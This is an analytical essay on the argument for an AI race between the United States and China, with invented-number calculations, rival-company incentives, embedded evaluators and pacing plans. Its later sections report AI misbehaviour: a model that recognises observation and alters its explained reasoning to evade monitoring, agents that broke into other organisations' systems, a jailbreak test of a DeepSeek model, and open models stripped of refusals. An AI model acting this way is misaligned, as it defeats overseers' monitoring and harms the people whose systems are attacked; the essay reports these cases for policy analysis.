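Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

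Situational Awareness argues that AI could create the same gap. Billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than ten years, so a country one to three years behind in AI might be decades behind in weapons. Aschenbrenner expects that even nuclear weapons would not protect it, because the leading country could find its submarines and sabotage its missiles before it fired them. Amodei is less certain about this, but he does not want to rely on nuclear deterrence either. He worries most that each generation of AI will help build the next, so that a small lead grows until nobody can catch up.

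Critics dispute that a lead in AI models would turn into domination in this way, but the argument can hold even if no one gains a decisive advantage. Amodei also considers a world where several powers have equally strong AI and none can conquer the others. Each could still use its machines against its own people, who would have no such machines themselves. He compares this to the rival dictatorships in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

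This weaker version is easier to believe, but it does less to justify a race. If China's rulers can repress their citizens with the second-best machines, those citizens gain nothing from the United States having the best. They would benefit only if their government could not build such machines at all, which is a reason to restrict its supply of chips and has little to do with how fast American companies work. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a related point against Amodei, who accepts that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. The essay argues that authoritarianism concerns how a state treats its own people, and that other countries should ask whether the state is aggressive.

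### Why robots matter

Tyrants have always needed other people to carry out their orders. To put down a protest, a ruler needs police to find the organisers, officers to pass on the order to shoot, and soldiers to obey it. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn the victims. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow and failed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament.

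If an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through ten commanders, each of whom obeys nine times out of ten regardless of the others, all ten will obey only 35 percent of the time. If a single operator can send the same order to a fleet of armed drones, and is equally likely to obey, the drones will fire 90 percent of the time. If the ruler is the operator, the drones will always fire. Real commanders influence one another, so these figures are only an illustration, but removing a person from the chain removes a chance of refusal. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

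AI could also replace police informers. In Amodei's example, the US government could probably record every conversation in a public place without breaking the Constitution, but until now nobody could listen to all the recordings. AI could transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the four tools that worry him: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda that works on each person for years, and an AI strategist that he calls a "virtual Bismarck".

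Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes how Chinese security agencies in Xinjiang have already combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers could not have managed. It adds that China's army is buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic fears that more capable AI would make repression cheaper and remove the need for human enforcers, a need that has limited every authoritarian government so far.

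Aschenbrenner concluded that such a dictatorship could last forever, because an obedient robot army would end the risk of coups and popular revolts. This is why he thinks an authoritarian victory would be so much worse than a democratic one. He admits that he does not know what the right values are, and his case does not rest on American values being right. He wants a society that can find out and correct its mistakes, which would be impossible under a ruler whom nobody could remove.

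But the same machines would weaken the checks on a democratic government. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his reply *On The Adolescence of Technology*, notes that Amodei ranks democracies that are strong in AI second among the owners he fears, behind China's government but ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. Mowshowitz adds that democracies have been strong partly because they needed their people to fight, work and have ideas, and that this need may disappear. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

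Amodei would limit what democracies may do with AI. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and place autonomous weapons under close oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive. Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, and that AI projects audit their own systems for secret loyalties. The argument that the real choice is who owns the machines depends on such safeguards, because it assumes that the democratic owner will remain democratic after winning.

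### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic developed the argument into forecasts and policies. It expects AI on the level of Amodei's "country of geniuses" by 2028, and describes two ways the competition could look by then.

In one scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a model with a major new ability, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and the United States has enough influence to bring Beijing into agreements on how countries should use the technology. In the other scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China's economy and army adopt AI faster than America's do, its hackers get further into foreign power grids and networks, and cheap Chinese systems spread through poorer countries.

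According to Anthropic, computing power separates the two futures. It cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese developers have still kept up by smuggling in American chips, renting data centres abroad and copying American models. The copying, called distillation, means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic recommends closing the loopholes in chip controls, punishing distillation and promoting American AI abroad.

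Anthropic does not quite agree with Trump's slogan. It writes that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects a long contest for advantage. It also accepts much of the case against racing. It warns that if China were level with the United States, companies on both sides would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them, so it concludes that the United States should get far enough ahead to be careful.

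Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this, because a bigger lead lets the leader take more precautions. But in the model, the follower becomes more reckless the more it fears the leader winning. A country has good reason to fear this if it learns that its rival means to dominate AI in every field and use its lead to set terms. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, a research group, that China might act against Taiwan or sabotage American projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Situational Awareness concedes that each side would be strongly tempted to disable the other's data centres before it was too late.

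### What the speakers stand to gain

Most of the people who make this argument would profit if others believed it. Aschenbrenner called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, and Transformer puts the fund's assets at more than $1.5 billion. Palantir won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion while urging the government to spend more on AI to counter China.

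Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that copy its models, and all three of its recommendations would help it against them. It also has a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million, according to The Decoder. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a positioning statement from a billionaire asking society to restrain a technology his own company was racing to build. Trump benefits politically from the idea of a race the country must win, because it is a reason to leave companies alone and to trust the president with the result. Several of the largest AI companies each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund.

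The argument can mislead. According to Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was only a sales pitch.

People can benefit from a conclusion and still be right, and the other side has interests too. Transformer's main funder, for example, is a foundation that works on catastrophic risks. It is more revealing that people who agree America must win recommend opposite policies, each of which suits them. Anthropic, which trains models, wants to keep American chips out of China, while Nvidia, which sells chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Agreeing that America must win therefore settles very little about what it should do. Claims that are hard to check, such as how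 fast China is moving and what it intends, deserve the most caution.

### The choice in numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much each part of the argument matters. Suppose a safe win by us is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win by the rival is worth v. If we race, the chance of disaster is 20 percent and our chance of being first is 90 percent. If we slow down, those chances fall to 10 percent and 60 percent. The calculation assumes for now that the chance of disaster is the same whoever wins.

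Racing avoids disaster 80 percent of the time, and in nine tenths of those cases we are the winner. It is therefore worth

0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1v) = 0.72 + 0.08v.

Slowing down avoids disaster 90 percent of the time, and in six tenths of those cases we are the winner. It is worth

0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v) = 0.54 + 0.36v.

Racing is better if 0.18 is more than 0.28v, so v must be below about 0.64. Someone who puts v at 0.5 gets 0.76 for racing and 0.72 for slowing down. Someone who puts v at 0.8 gets 0.78 for racing and 0.83 for slowing down. They can agree about every probability and still choose differently, because they disagree about how bad a Chinese victory would be.

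In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a rival's safe success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. This is the same quantity as v, so racing is better in this calculation if enmity is above about 0.36. Higher enmity therefore makes a race more dangerous in their model and also strengthens the case for joining it in this calculation. Two governments with good reason to fear each other can each be right to race, judged by its own values, and together produce a race that neither wanted.

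The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Racing is worth | Slowing is worth | Racing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.72 + 0.08v | 0.54 + 0.36v | v is below 0.64 |
| The rival's machines carry a 40% risk | 0.72 + 0.06v | 0.54 + 0.24v | v is below 1 |
| The rival's risk is 40% if we race, 20% if we slow | 0.72 + 0.06v | 0.54 + 0.32v | v is below 0.69 |
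| The rival speeds up too, so racing gives us only a 70% chance of being first | 0.56 + 0.24v | 0.54 + 0.36v | v is below 0.17 |
| We are still first 80% of the time if we slow | 0.72 + 0.08v | 0.72 + 0.18v | v is below 0 |
| Racing carries a 40% risk | 0.54 + 0.06v | 0.54 + 0.36v | v is below 0 |

The argument that the real choice is who owns the machines is strongest when the rival is careless. If the rival's machines have a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster however fast we go, racing is better for any v below 1, so even someone who hardly minds a Chinese victory should race. Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results by 2025. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared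 with 8 percent for American models. But that test measured misuse, so it is weak evidence about which country's machines are more likely to escape control.

Why the rival is careless also matters. If it cuts corners because we are racing, and would halve its risk if we slowed down, the threshold falls back to 0.69. If it responds to our racing by speeding up too, we take on the extra danger for a much smaller gain in our chance of being first, and racing makes sense only for someone who considers a Chinese victory almost as bad as a disaster.

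The last two rows show when the argument fails altogether. A developer with a comfortable lead can slow down and still probably win, so racing adds danger for little benefit. If racing carries a 40 percent risk, slowing down is at least as good even for someone who puts v at 0. Only someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be worse than the disaster, and so gives v a negative value, should still race. Compton's first reaction to the risk from the atomic bomb implies the opposite view, with v above 0.

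Trump's position assumes different numbers. If racing adds no danger, it only raises our chance of winning, so it is the better choice for anyone who wants us to win. His conclusion follows from his premises, so the dispute with him is about whether racing adds danger.

The value of 1 for a safe win by us may also be too high. If such a win brings a substantial risk of a coup or of an unaccountable company, it may be worth only 0.7. On the starting numbers, racing is then better if v is below 0.45. The case for racing depends on the difference between the two owners, so every doubt about the democratic one weakens it.

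### "If we do not build it, someone less careful will"

Companies use a version of the argument about themselves, saying that a cautious developer should stay at the front because a less careful rival would take its place if it dropped out. This version assumes only that the company is safer than whoever would replace it, and makes no claim about China or democracy.

An example with invented numbers shows how a more careful company can lower the risk of disaster by joining the race. Suppose four companies are equally likely to win, and whichever wins has a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster. A fifth company with a 15 percent risk joins, and all five are equally likely to win. The overall chance of disaster falls from 25 to 23 percent, because the more careful company wins one time in five.

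A small increase in the other developers' risk would cancel that gain. If the newcomer makes the other four hurry, and their risk rises from 25 percent to more than 27.5 percent, the world would have been safer without it. At 28 percent, for example, the overall chance becomes 25.4 percent. The industry's history makes this a serious concern. According to Transformer, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. The two companies now lead the field and push each other to move faster.

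The argument also assumes that rivals would fully make up for a company that held back. Gan's scenario suggests that they would not, because when one of his three developers slows down, the other two feel less pressure and also slow down, though not as much. So even if others would build the machines anyway, one company's restraint could make their arrival less dangerous.

The standard objection is that every rival can say the same. If five companies each believe that the other four are less careful, all five have a reason to race, and at least four of them are wrong about being the safest. A reckless company can make this claim as easily as a careful one, and its staff may sincerely believe it, so outsiders can't use the claim to judge which company to trust.

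The reply is that even if every rival claims to be careful, some do take more care than others, and outsiders can find out which from what the companies do. Amodei's example is the filters Anthropic runs to block help with biological weapons, which for some models take up close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users. Other companies have similar filters, but not all do, and no law requires them. Anthropic has also let in outside evaluators, which gives another way to test the claim. The objection is therefore a reason not to take a company's word for its own caution, but it doesn't refute a claim that others can check.

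Even a true claim may not help much if the danger depends only on the least careful developer, as it does in Polborn's model. Amodei partly agrees. He writes that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices, and concludes that only legislation can solve the problem.

When the heads of the AI companies called for regulation in September, David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", as Superville and Tang report. This is a fair reply to the companies as a group, since together they set the pace in America, but less fair to any one of them, which can stop only itself. A joint agreement to slow down may also need the government's help because of competition law.

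A company that sincerely relies on the replacement argument should welcome a rule that binds all its rivals, since the rule would remove the careless competitor it fears. A company's record on legislation is therefore a good test of its sincerity, and the industry's record is mixed. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that opposed SB 1047, a California bill to require safety testing of powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would let China take the lead. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic also argued against the bill, even though it was narrow. Anthropic later supported two milder laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require developers to disclose their safety practices but do not make them slow down.

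## The case that competition makes AI safer

Anthropic defends its place at the front of the AI race by arguing that a careful competitor makes its rivals more careful too. Others think competition lowers the risks of AI no matter who leads. They make three independent claims: rivals copy one another's precautions to win staff and customers, buyers avoid products that fail, and no developer can dominate the rest while several are strong.

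### How recruits could make rivals safer

In November 2026 Amodei gave his fullest account of the race to the top. When one company adopts a precaution before its rivals, some good engineers choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks each of them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he wrote, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the precaution. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He described the method more bluntly in a 2024 talk, which appears in Fore (2026), *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. Recruits send the rival a list of their reasons, he said, and after five lists the rival "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same work.

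The method could work because skilled people are scarce. Competitors offer top engineers salaries of eight or nine figures, according to Karpf. A company that keeps losing engineers over the same issue therefore has a financial reason to fix it. Polborn's race model does not include this effect.

Mowshowitz likes the idea, but he pointed out in his reply to the November essay that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of. Rivals may therefore overestimate how much the precaution matters to recruits. Recruits can also reward only the precautions they have heard about, which favours those a company can announce.

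Staff can also put pressure on a company by leaving. Shortly before Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the Anthropic scientist Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that the company and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". Sharma (2026), in *From AI race to AI brakes*, counts the resignation among the events that led rival executives to agree in public that AI was advancing too fast.

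### How far rivals have copied one another

Most of the evidence for Amodei's success comes from Amodei himself, so it is better to look at what rivals have copied. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that promised stronger safeguards as its models gained dangerous abilities. It was the first of its kind, and other leading companies followed, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). OpenAI published its version that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. Governments also contributed by getting sixteen companies to promise such policies at a summit in Seoul that same month. Rivals can also copy a weakened commitment, and Anthropic had dropped one of its original promises by May 2025.

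Embedded evaluators have spread faster. These are outside experts who work inside a developer with much the same access as its employees, so they can study models during training and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. The practice took shape over nine months in 2026:

- **February and March.** Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models in a trial, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).
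- **12 September.** Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day.
- **Late September.** The companies that signed the accord with Trump pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes.
- **15 October.** Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).
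- **16 November.** OpenAI named four organisations that would work inside the company, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

No law required any of this, and OpenAI took about two months to act on its pledge. But OpenAI's version is weaker than Anthropic's. Six METR employees have offices at Anthropic and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, though they cannot see customer data or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR can dispute the redactions in public. These details come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story that also reports that both companies at first sought much more control over what evaluators could publish.

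Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, Transluce has six weeks there, and METR's first task is to study a single large training run. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem free to talk to employees. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a central part of Amodei's proposal. The programme also falls short of the continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, that GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) had recommended in September. OpenAI answers that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the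 arrangement.

Competition may have played no part in OpenAI's decision. OpenAI described the programme as part of its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Its agents had broken into other organisations' systems over the summer, and California sued the company the same week. The dates are therefore good evidence that safety practices spread between rivals, but poor evidence that competition for recruits and customers was the reason.

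Copying a practice also helps only as much as the practice works. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure test results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test. Companies could compete to host evaluators and still miss the most dangerous faults.

### Why leading by example also speeds up the race

Anthropic sets its example by building some of the most capable AI in the world. Mowshowitz argues that this encourages rivals to copy both its precautions and its speed. He considers the precautions "woefully inadequate", so he thinks they don't make up for the added speed. Amodei expects well-chosen precautions to make the risks very small, so he can accept some added speed.

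Amodei admits that Anthropic's lead gives it influence and also speeds up the field, but he adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz takes the footnote's point as a reason for Anthropic not to lead, since it could influence its rivals from second place while pushing them less hard.

In the invented example of a careful newcomer, its arrival made the other four companies hurry, which raised their risk of disaster from 25 to 28 percent and cancelled the benefit of its own care. Suppose the others also copy its precautions, and this lowers their risk by five percentage points, to 23 percent. The overall risk then falls to 21.4 percent. The newcomer reduces the overall risk as long as the others' risk ends up below 27.5 percent, so copying does not have to cancel the effect of the added haste completely.

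Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei says the record of his company, Anthropic, supports the strategy, and that it has several times given up revenue or a good part of its lead to act on its principles. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. Amodei does not rely on imitation alone, and now wants a law that would require testing and embedded evaluators and limit the speed of development.

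### What buyers can see and what they cannot

Companies also have a simpler reason to make AI safe, since customers avoid products that go wrong. Progress on everyday faults can be quick. In one of OpenAI's internal tests of model behavior during computer use, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 percent with GPT-6 Astra, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026).

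But OpenAI found the reasoning of the newer model, Astra, harder to monitor, a flaw that few customers would notice. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In tests, Astra began to recognise when it was being observed and changed its explanations. OpenAI says Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Customers who just want a task done have little reason to pay for reasoning that engineers can read, though engineers may need it to catch a model that is working against them.

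Buyers can punish a fault only if it hurts them and they can trace it to the product. The attacks of summer 2026 hurt Hugging Face and the computer systems of the Australian and Canadian governments. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* (2026) recounts that OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model in the Hugging Face case. Dissatisfied customers therefore had no product to stop buying. If more of the danger arises inside companies before release, buyers can do less about it.

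A developer may skip worthwhile testing when some of the harm would fall on outsiders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a month of extra testing would cost a developer $10 million and prevent an expected $4 million of damage to customers and $20 million of damage to outsiders. Well-informed customers would pay up to $4 million more for the tested product, so the developer would lose at least $6 million by testing. It skips the test, although the test would have prevented an expected $24 million of damage. If a court could make the developer pay for half the damage to outsiders, testing would save it another $10 million and become worthwhile.

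California is trying to impose such a cost by suing OpenAI. In the suit, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026). Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, but he also wants regulation, because he does not think liability is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees. A company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Fore puts Anthropic's market value after its November share sale at $1.35 trillion, and a severe pandemic could cost several times as much, so even a perfect court would leave the public to bear part of the worst harm.

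Market pressure can also make misuse easier, because some buyers want models for harmful uses. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, outsiders can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests and share the modified version. Many such versions are available on Hugging Face and other platforms. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, told Tom's Hardware that these changes do not make the models more capable, but that the models will answer questions they would once have refused. A developer that competes for these users has a reason to weaken its safeguards.

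### One project or several

The argument that rivals hold each other's power in check does not assume that any of them will behave well. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tested it by asking what would change if Western countries, in practice mainly the United States, merged their efforts to build AGI into a single project. The table summarises their answers.

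| Harm | Effect of merging | What could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Haste among Western developers | Probably less | Regulation might also slow several projects, and rivals may compete on safety |
| Haste to beat China | Unclear | China might merge its own projects and speed up |
| Terrorists or other small groups stealing a model | Probably less likely | The government might protect several projects well enough |
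| China stealing a model | Unclear | One project would be harder to rob but more worth robbing |
| Concentrated power | Worse | Careful design might limit it |

China makes it difficult to compare a single Western project with competing companies. A single project could pool the West's computing power and extend its lead, which would leave more time for caution later. But China might do the same, or try to slow the project by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had created a project to beat China would also find it hard to justify a pause. And one large project would have to protect more buildings and people than any single company does now, so it might not be harder to break into.

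Competition has a clearer effect on how concentrated power becomes. If there were only one project, few people outside it would have the expertise to notice if its managers had trained a model to secretly serve them. Other people would have worse access to advanced AI, because the managers would not need to sell their best systems to keep up with a competitor. The project would also work more closely with the government than several projects could, since they would all have to deal with the same president. Hadshar and Davidson concede that the project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and could accept legal limits on its activities. But its managers or the government could later reverse these policies, whereas companies with rivals must keep selling to survive.

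That contrast is weaker than it seems, because leading companies already keep their most capable systems in-house. Competition makes them sell good systems, but not necessarily their best ones.

Rivals can also inspect one another's models, a peer check that a single project would lack. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and OpenAI published its findings that August. According to Sharma, Musk has proposed that competitors examine each other's models before release.

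Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain and think anyone confident that a merger would be good should be less so. Their guess depends partly on their estimate, which others could reject, that the chance of misaligned AI causing a catastrophe is below 10 percent. A much higher chance would favour a merger if the merger slowed the race.

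They also thought it "pretty feasible" for governments to regulate the worst effects of racing between Western projects. This has proved harder than it looked in 2024. According to NPR, the September 2026 accord signalled that the government would not regulate for now. If regulation never comes, the alternative to a single project is several companies racing under voluntary promises, which makes merging them look better. But a government that cannot pass a testing law may be just as unlikely to design a single project with strong limits on its power.

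Rival AI projects stop limiting one another's power if one pulls far ahead. Hadshar and Davidson therefore suggest requiring the leader to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would limit the leader's advantage and power, but it would also spread dangerous abilities to more companies and leave the leader less room to slow down.

They also describe mixed arrangements. A central project could do only the expensive early training and the safety tests, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Or several companies could stay separate but need a central body's permission before training a much more capable system. This requirement would let that body slow all of them at once without owning the machines. Forethought has also looked beyond the West in *The International AGI Project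 Series* (2026), which examines a project run jointly by several governments.

### Would slowing down protect the companies in front?

If competition protects the public, an agreement among competitors to slow down could weaken that protection. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks many of the safety concerns are genuine. But he told Tom's Hardware that governments should not let the companies "basically form a safety cartel". A cartel is a group of rivals that agree to limit output or shut out competitors.

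The timing has aroused suspicion. Mozilla estimated in September that the best models with published weights were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Many of these open models are Chinese and cheaper to run. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, thinks American companies have both safety concerns and "some commercial anxiety". Alberto quotes a harsher claim from China's state-run Global Times, that the proposals would hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

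The American Conservative argues that strict rules would benefit established companies, because only they could afford to comply. It also questions the evaluators' independence. METR received part of its funding from a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. The magazine adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion to act as an evaluator, but Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for such work. That still gives Accenture a large commercial stake in a good relationship with the company it evaluates.

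Karpf expects evaluators to become too close to the industry even if nobody intends it, because someone who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk will eventually apply for a job there. Banks also have resident examiners, but governments put them there and can impose heavy fines. Without that government power, Karpf argues, the arrangement resembles the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the firm failed to stop.

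Amodei answers that Anthropic has long accepted accusations of "regulatory capture", meaning shaping rules to suit itself, as a consequence of asking for regulation. He wants a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. He also agrees that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. These positions would not help a cartel much, since companies would still face rules and legal claims they do not control.

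Whether a slowdown protects incumbents also depends on what the rules restrict. If every developer had to pay $50 million a year for audits, a company with revenue of $50 billion would hardly notice, but a start-up might have to close. A limit on how fast the most capable models can improve would have the opposite effect, because the leader would have to wait while its followers caught up. A government could exempt small developers from the audits and apply the speed limit only to the most capable systems. These rules would do little to protect the leader unless the government also banned cheaper foreign models or stopped developers from publishing their models' weights. Those measures would best support the charge of a cartel.

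American competition law complicates even sincere cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of prosecution may stop companies from cooperating on safety when this would clearly benefit the public. He proposes legal protection for some kinds of joint work, such as testing one another's models, reporting accidents and sharing computing power for safety research, which would also help smaller developers. The companies would still compete on their products. But his list also includes agreements to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. These conflict more sharply with competition law, because rivals who agree to delay their products are restricting output.

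A government could resolve much of this by setting the limits itself, so that companies would not have to negotiate them with one another. Von Thun favours something close to this, pointing to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general models to test them and report serious incidents. He also wants rules that make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. He and Amodei both want binding safety rules, and disagree mainly about how much influence the companies should have over their content.

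## The case for slowing down without giving up the lead

A developer that is ahead of its rivals can use part of its lead for safety work and still finish first. This is the idea behind pacing, which means slowing, but not stopping, the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, sets out the best-known plan for doing this.

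### Why 2026 and not 2023

In 2023 Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking, so researchers had little misbehaviour to study. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that matter, and researchers can investigate why. He thinks that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before models reach critical capability, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

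A developer could put off slowing down indefinitely by arguing that next year's models will teach researchers more than this year's. Amodei answers that the danger is growing too. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A slowdown is most useful after models become realistic enough to study and before their failures become catastrophic, and he believes this period has begun.

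The Indian Express reports that he would use the time for more careful day-to-day operations, alignment research, longer testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). He would not halt training. Each company would take as long as it needed to make a model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that the model was safe.

Other supporters want to slow only the automation of AI research. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan, who work on US policy at the Institute for Progress, use "pace" in this narrower sense. When AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, each generation can speed up the next, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Fist and Khan are unsure how close this is, but they recommend preparing now with steps that would have few downsides if the danger proved overblown. They also think good preparation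 might let AI progress faster than it does today while keeping the risks under control.

### From one company to two superpowers

Amodei's plan has three steps, and each requires more cooperation than the one before. A company can take the first step alone by letting in embedded evaluators and giving them desks, access badges and company laptops. This step makes the others possible, because a promise to slow down does little to reassure a rival that cannot tell whether the company is keeping it.

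In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The government would help where competition law prevents companies from agreeing on those limits. He wants companies to start on voluntary standards now, because laws take time to pass.

The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Kumari describes a ladder of possible agreements:

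- a ban on certain dangerous uses, such as AI help with biological weapons;
- tests of powerful models for acute risks before release;
- a global standards body, and perhaps a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement;
- a broad limit on the rate of AI development, which Amodei thinks would be much harder to achieve because each side would gain so much by cheating.

He says any such deal must either let each side reliably check the other or be narrow enough that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. A ban on help with biological weapons easily meets this condition, since a country that secretly broke it would not pull ahead in AI. Aschenbrenner argues that a treaty would collapse because a few months' lead could be decisive. His argument therefore applies to the most ambitious deals and hardly at all to the narrowest ones.

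### How much time a lead can buy

Until there is a deal with China, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead. Suppose, for illustration, that American developers are eight months ahead and Chinese developers keep going at full speed. If the Americans stop completely, their lead lasts eight months. At half speed it lasts 16 months, and they make eight months of progress instead of 16. At three-quarters speed it lasts 32 months, and they again give up eight months of progress. However they spread the delay, it can't total more than their lead without putting them behind. Eight months is less than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

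If a chip shortage holds Chinese developers to three-quarters speed, American developers can work at that speed for as long as they like without losing any of their lead. Each year at that pace gives them three extra months to do the same work, on top of the eight-month lead they started with. This is why Amodei combines pacing with the kind of chip controls and anti-copying measures that Anthropic proposed in May. He believes these could widen the lead over the next three to five years and give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

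In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a critic in The New Indian Express objects that Amodei's plan would have the United States slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The critic relies on a model by researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks. The critic thinks the plan would lead to Subversion, one of the model's four outcomes, in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. Yet by the critic's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing accident data with Beijing.

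The objection is fair about what would make China want to slow down. It does not show that chip controls are useless, because in the example above they gain time even if China's wish to catch up never changes. But they may also make China trust American offers less. Sharing evidence of accidents gives up little of the American lead, and only this measure might persuade Chinese officials that they are in danger too.

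### Rivals who agreed

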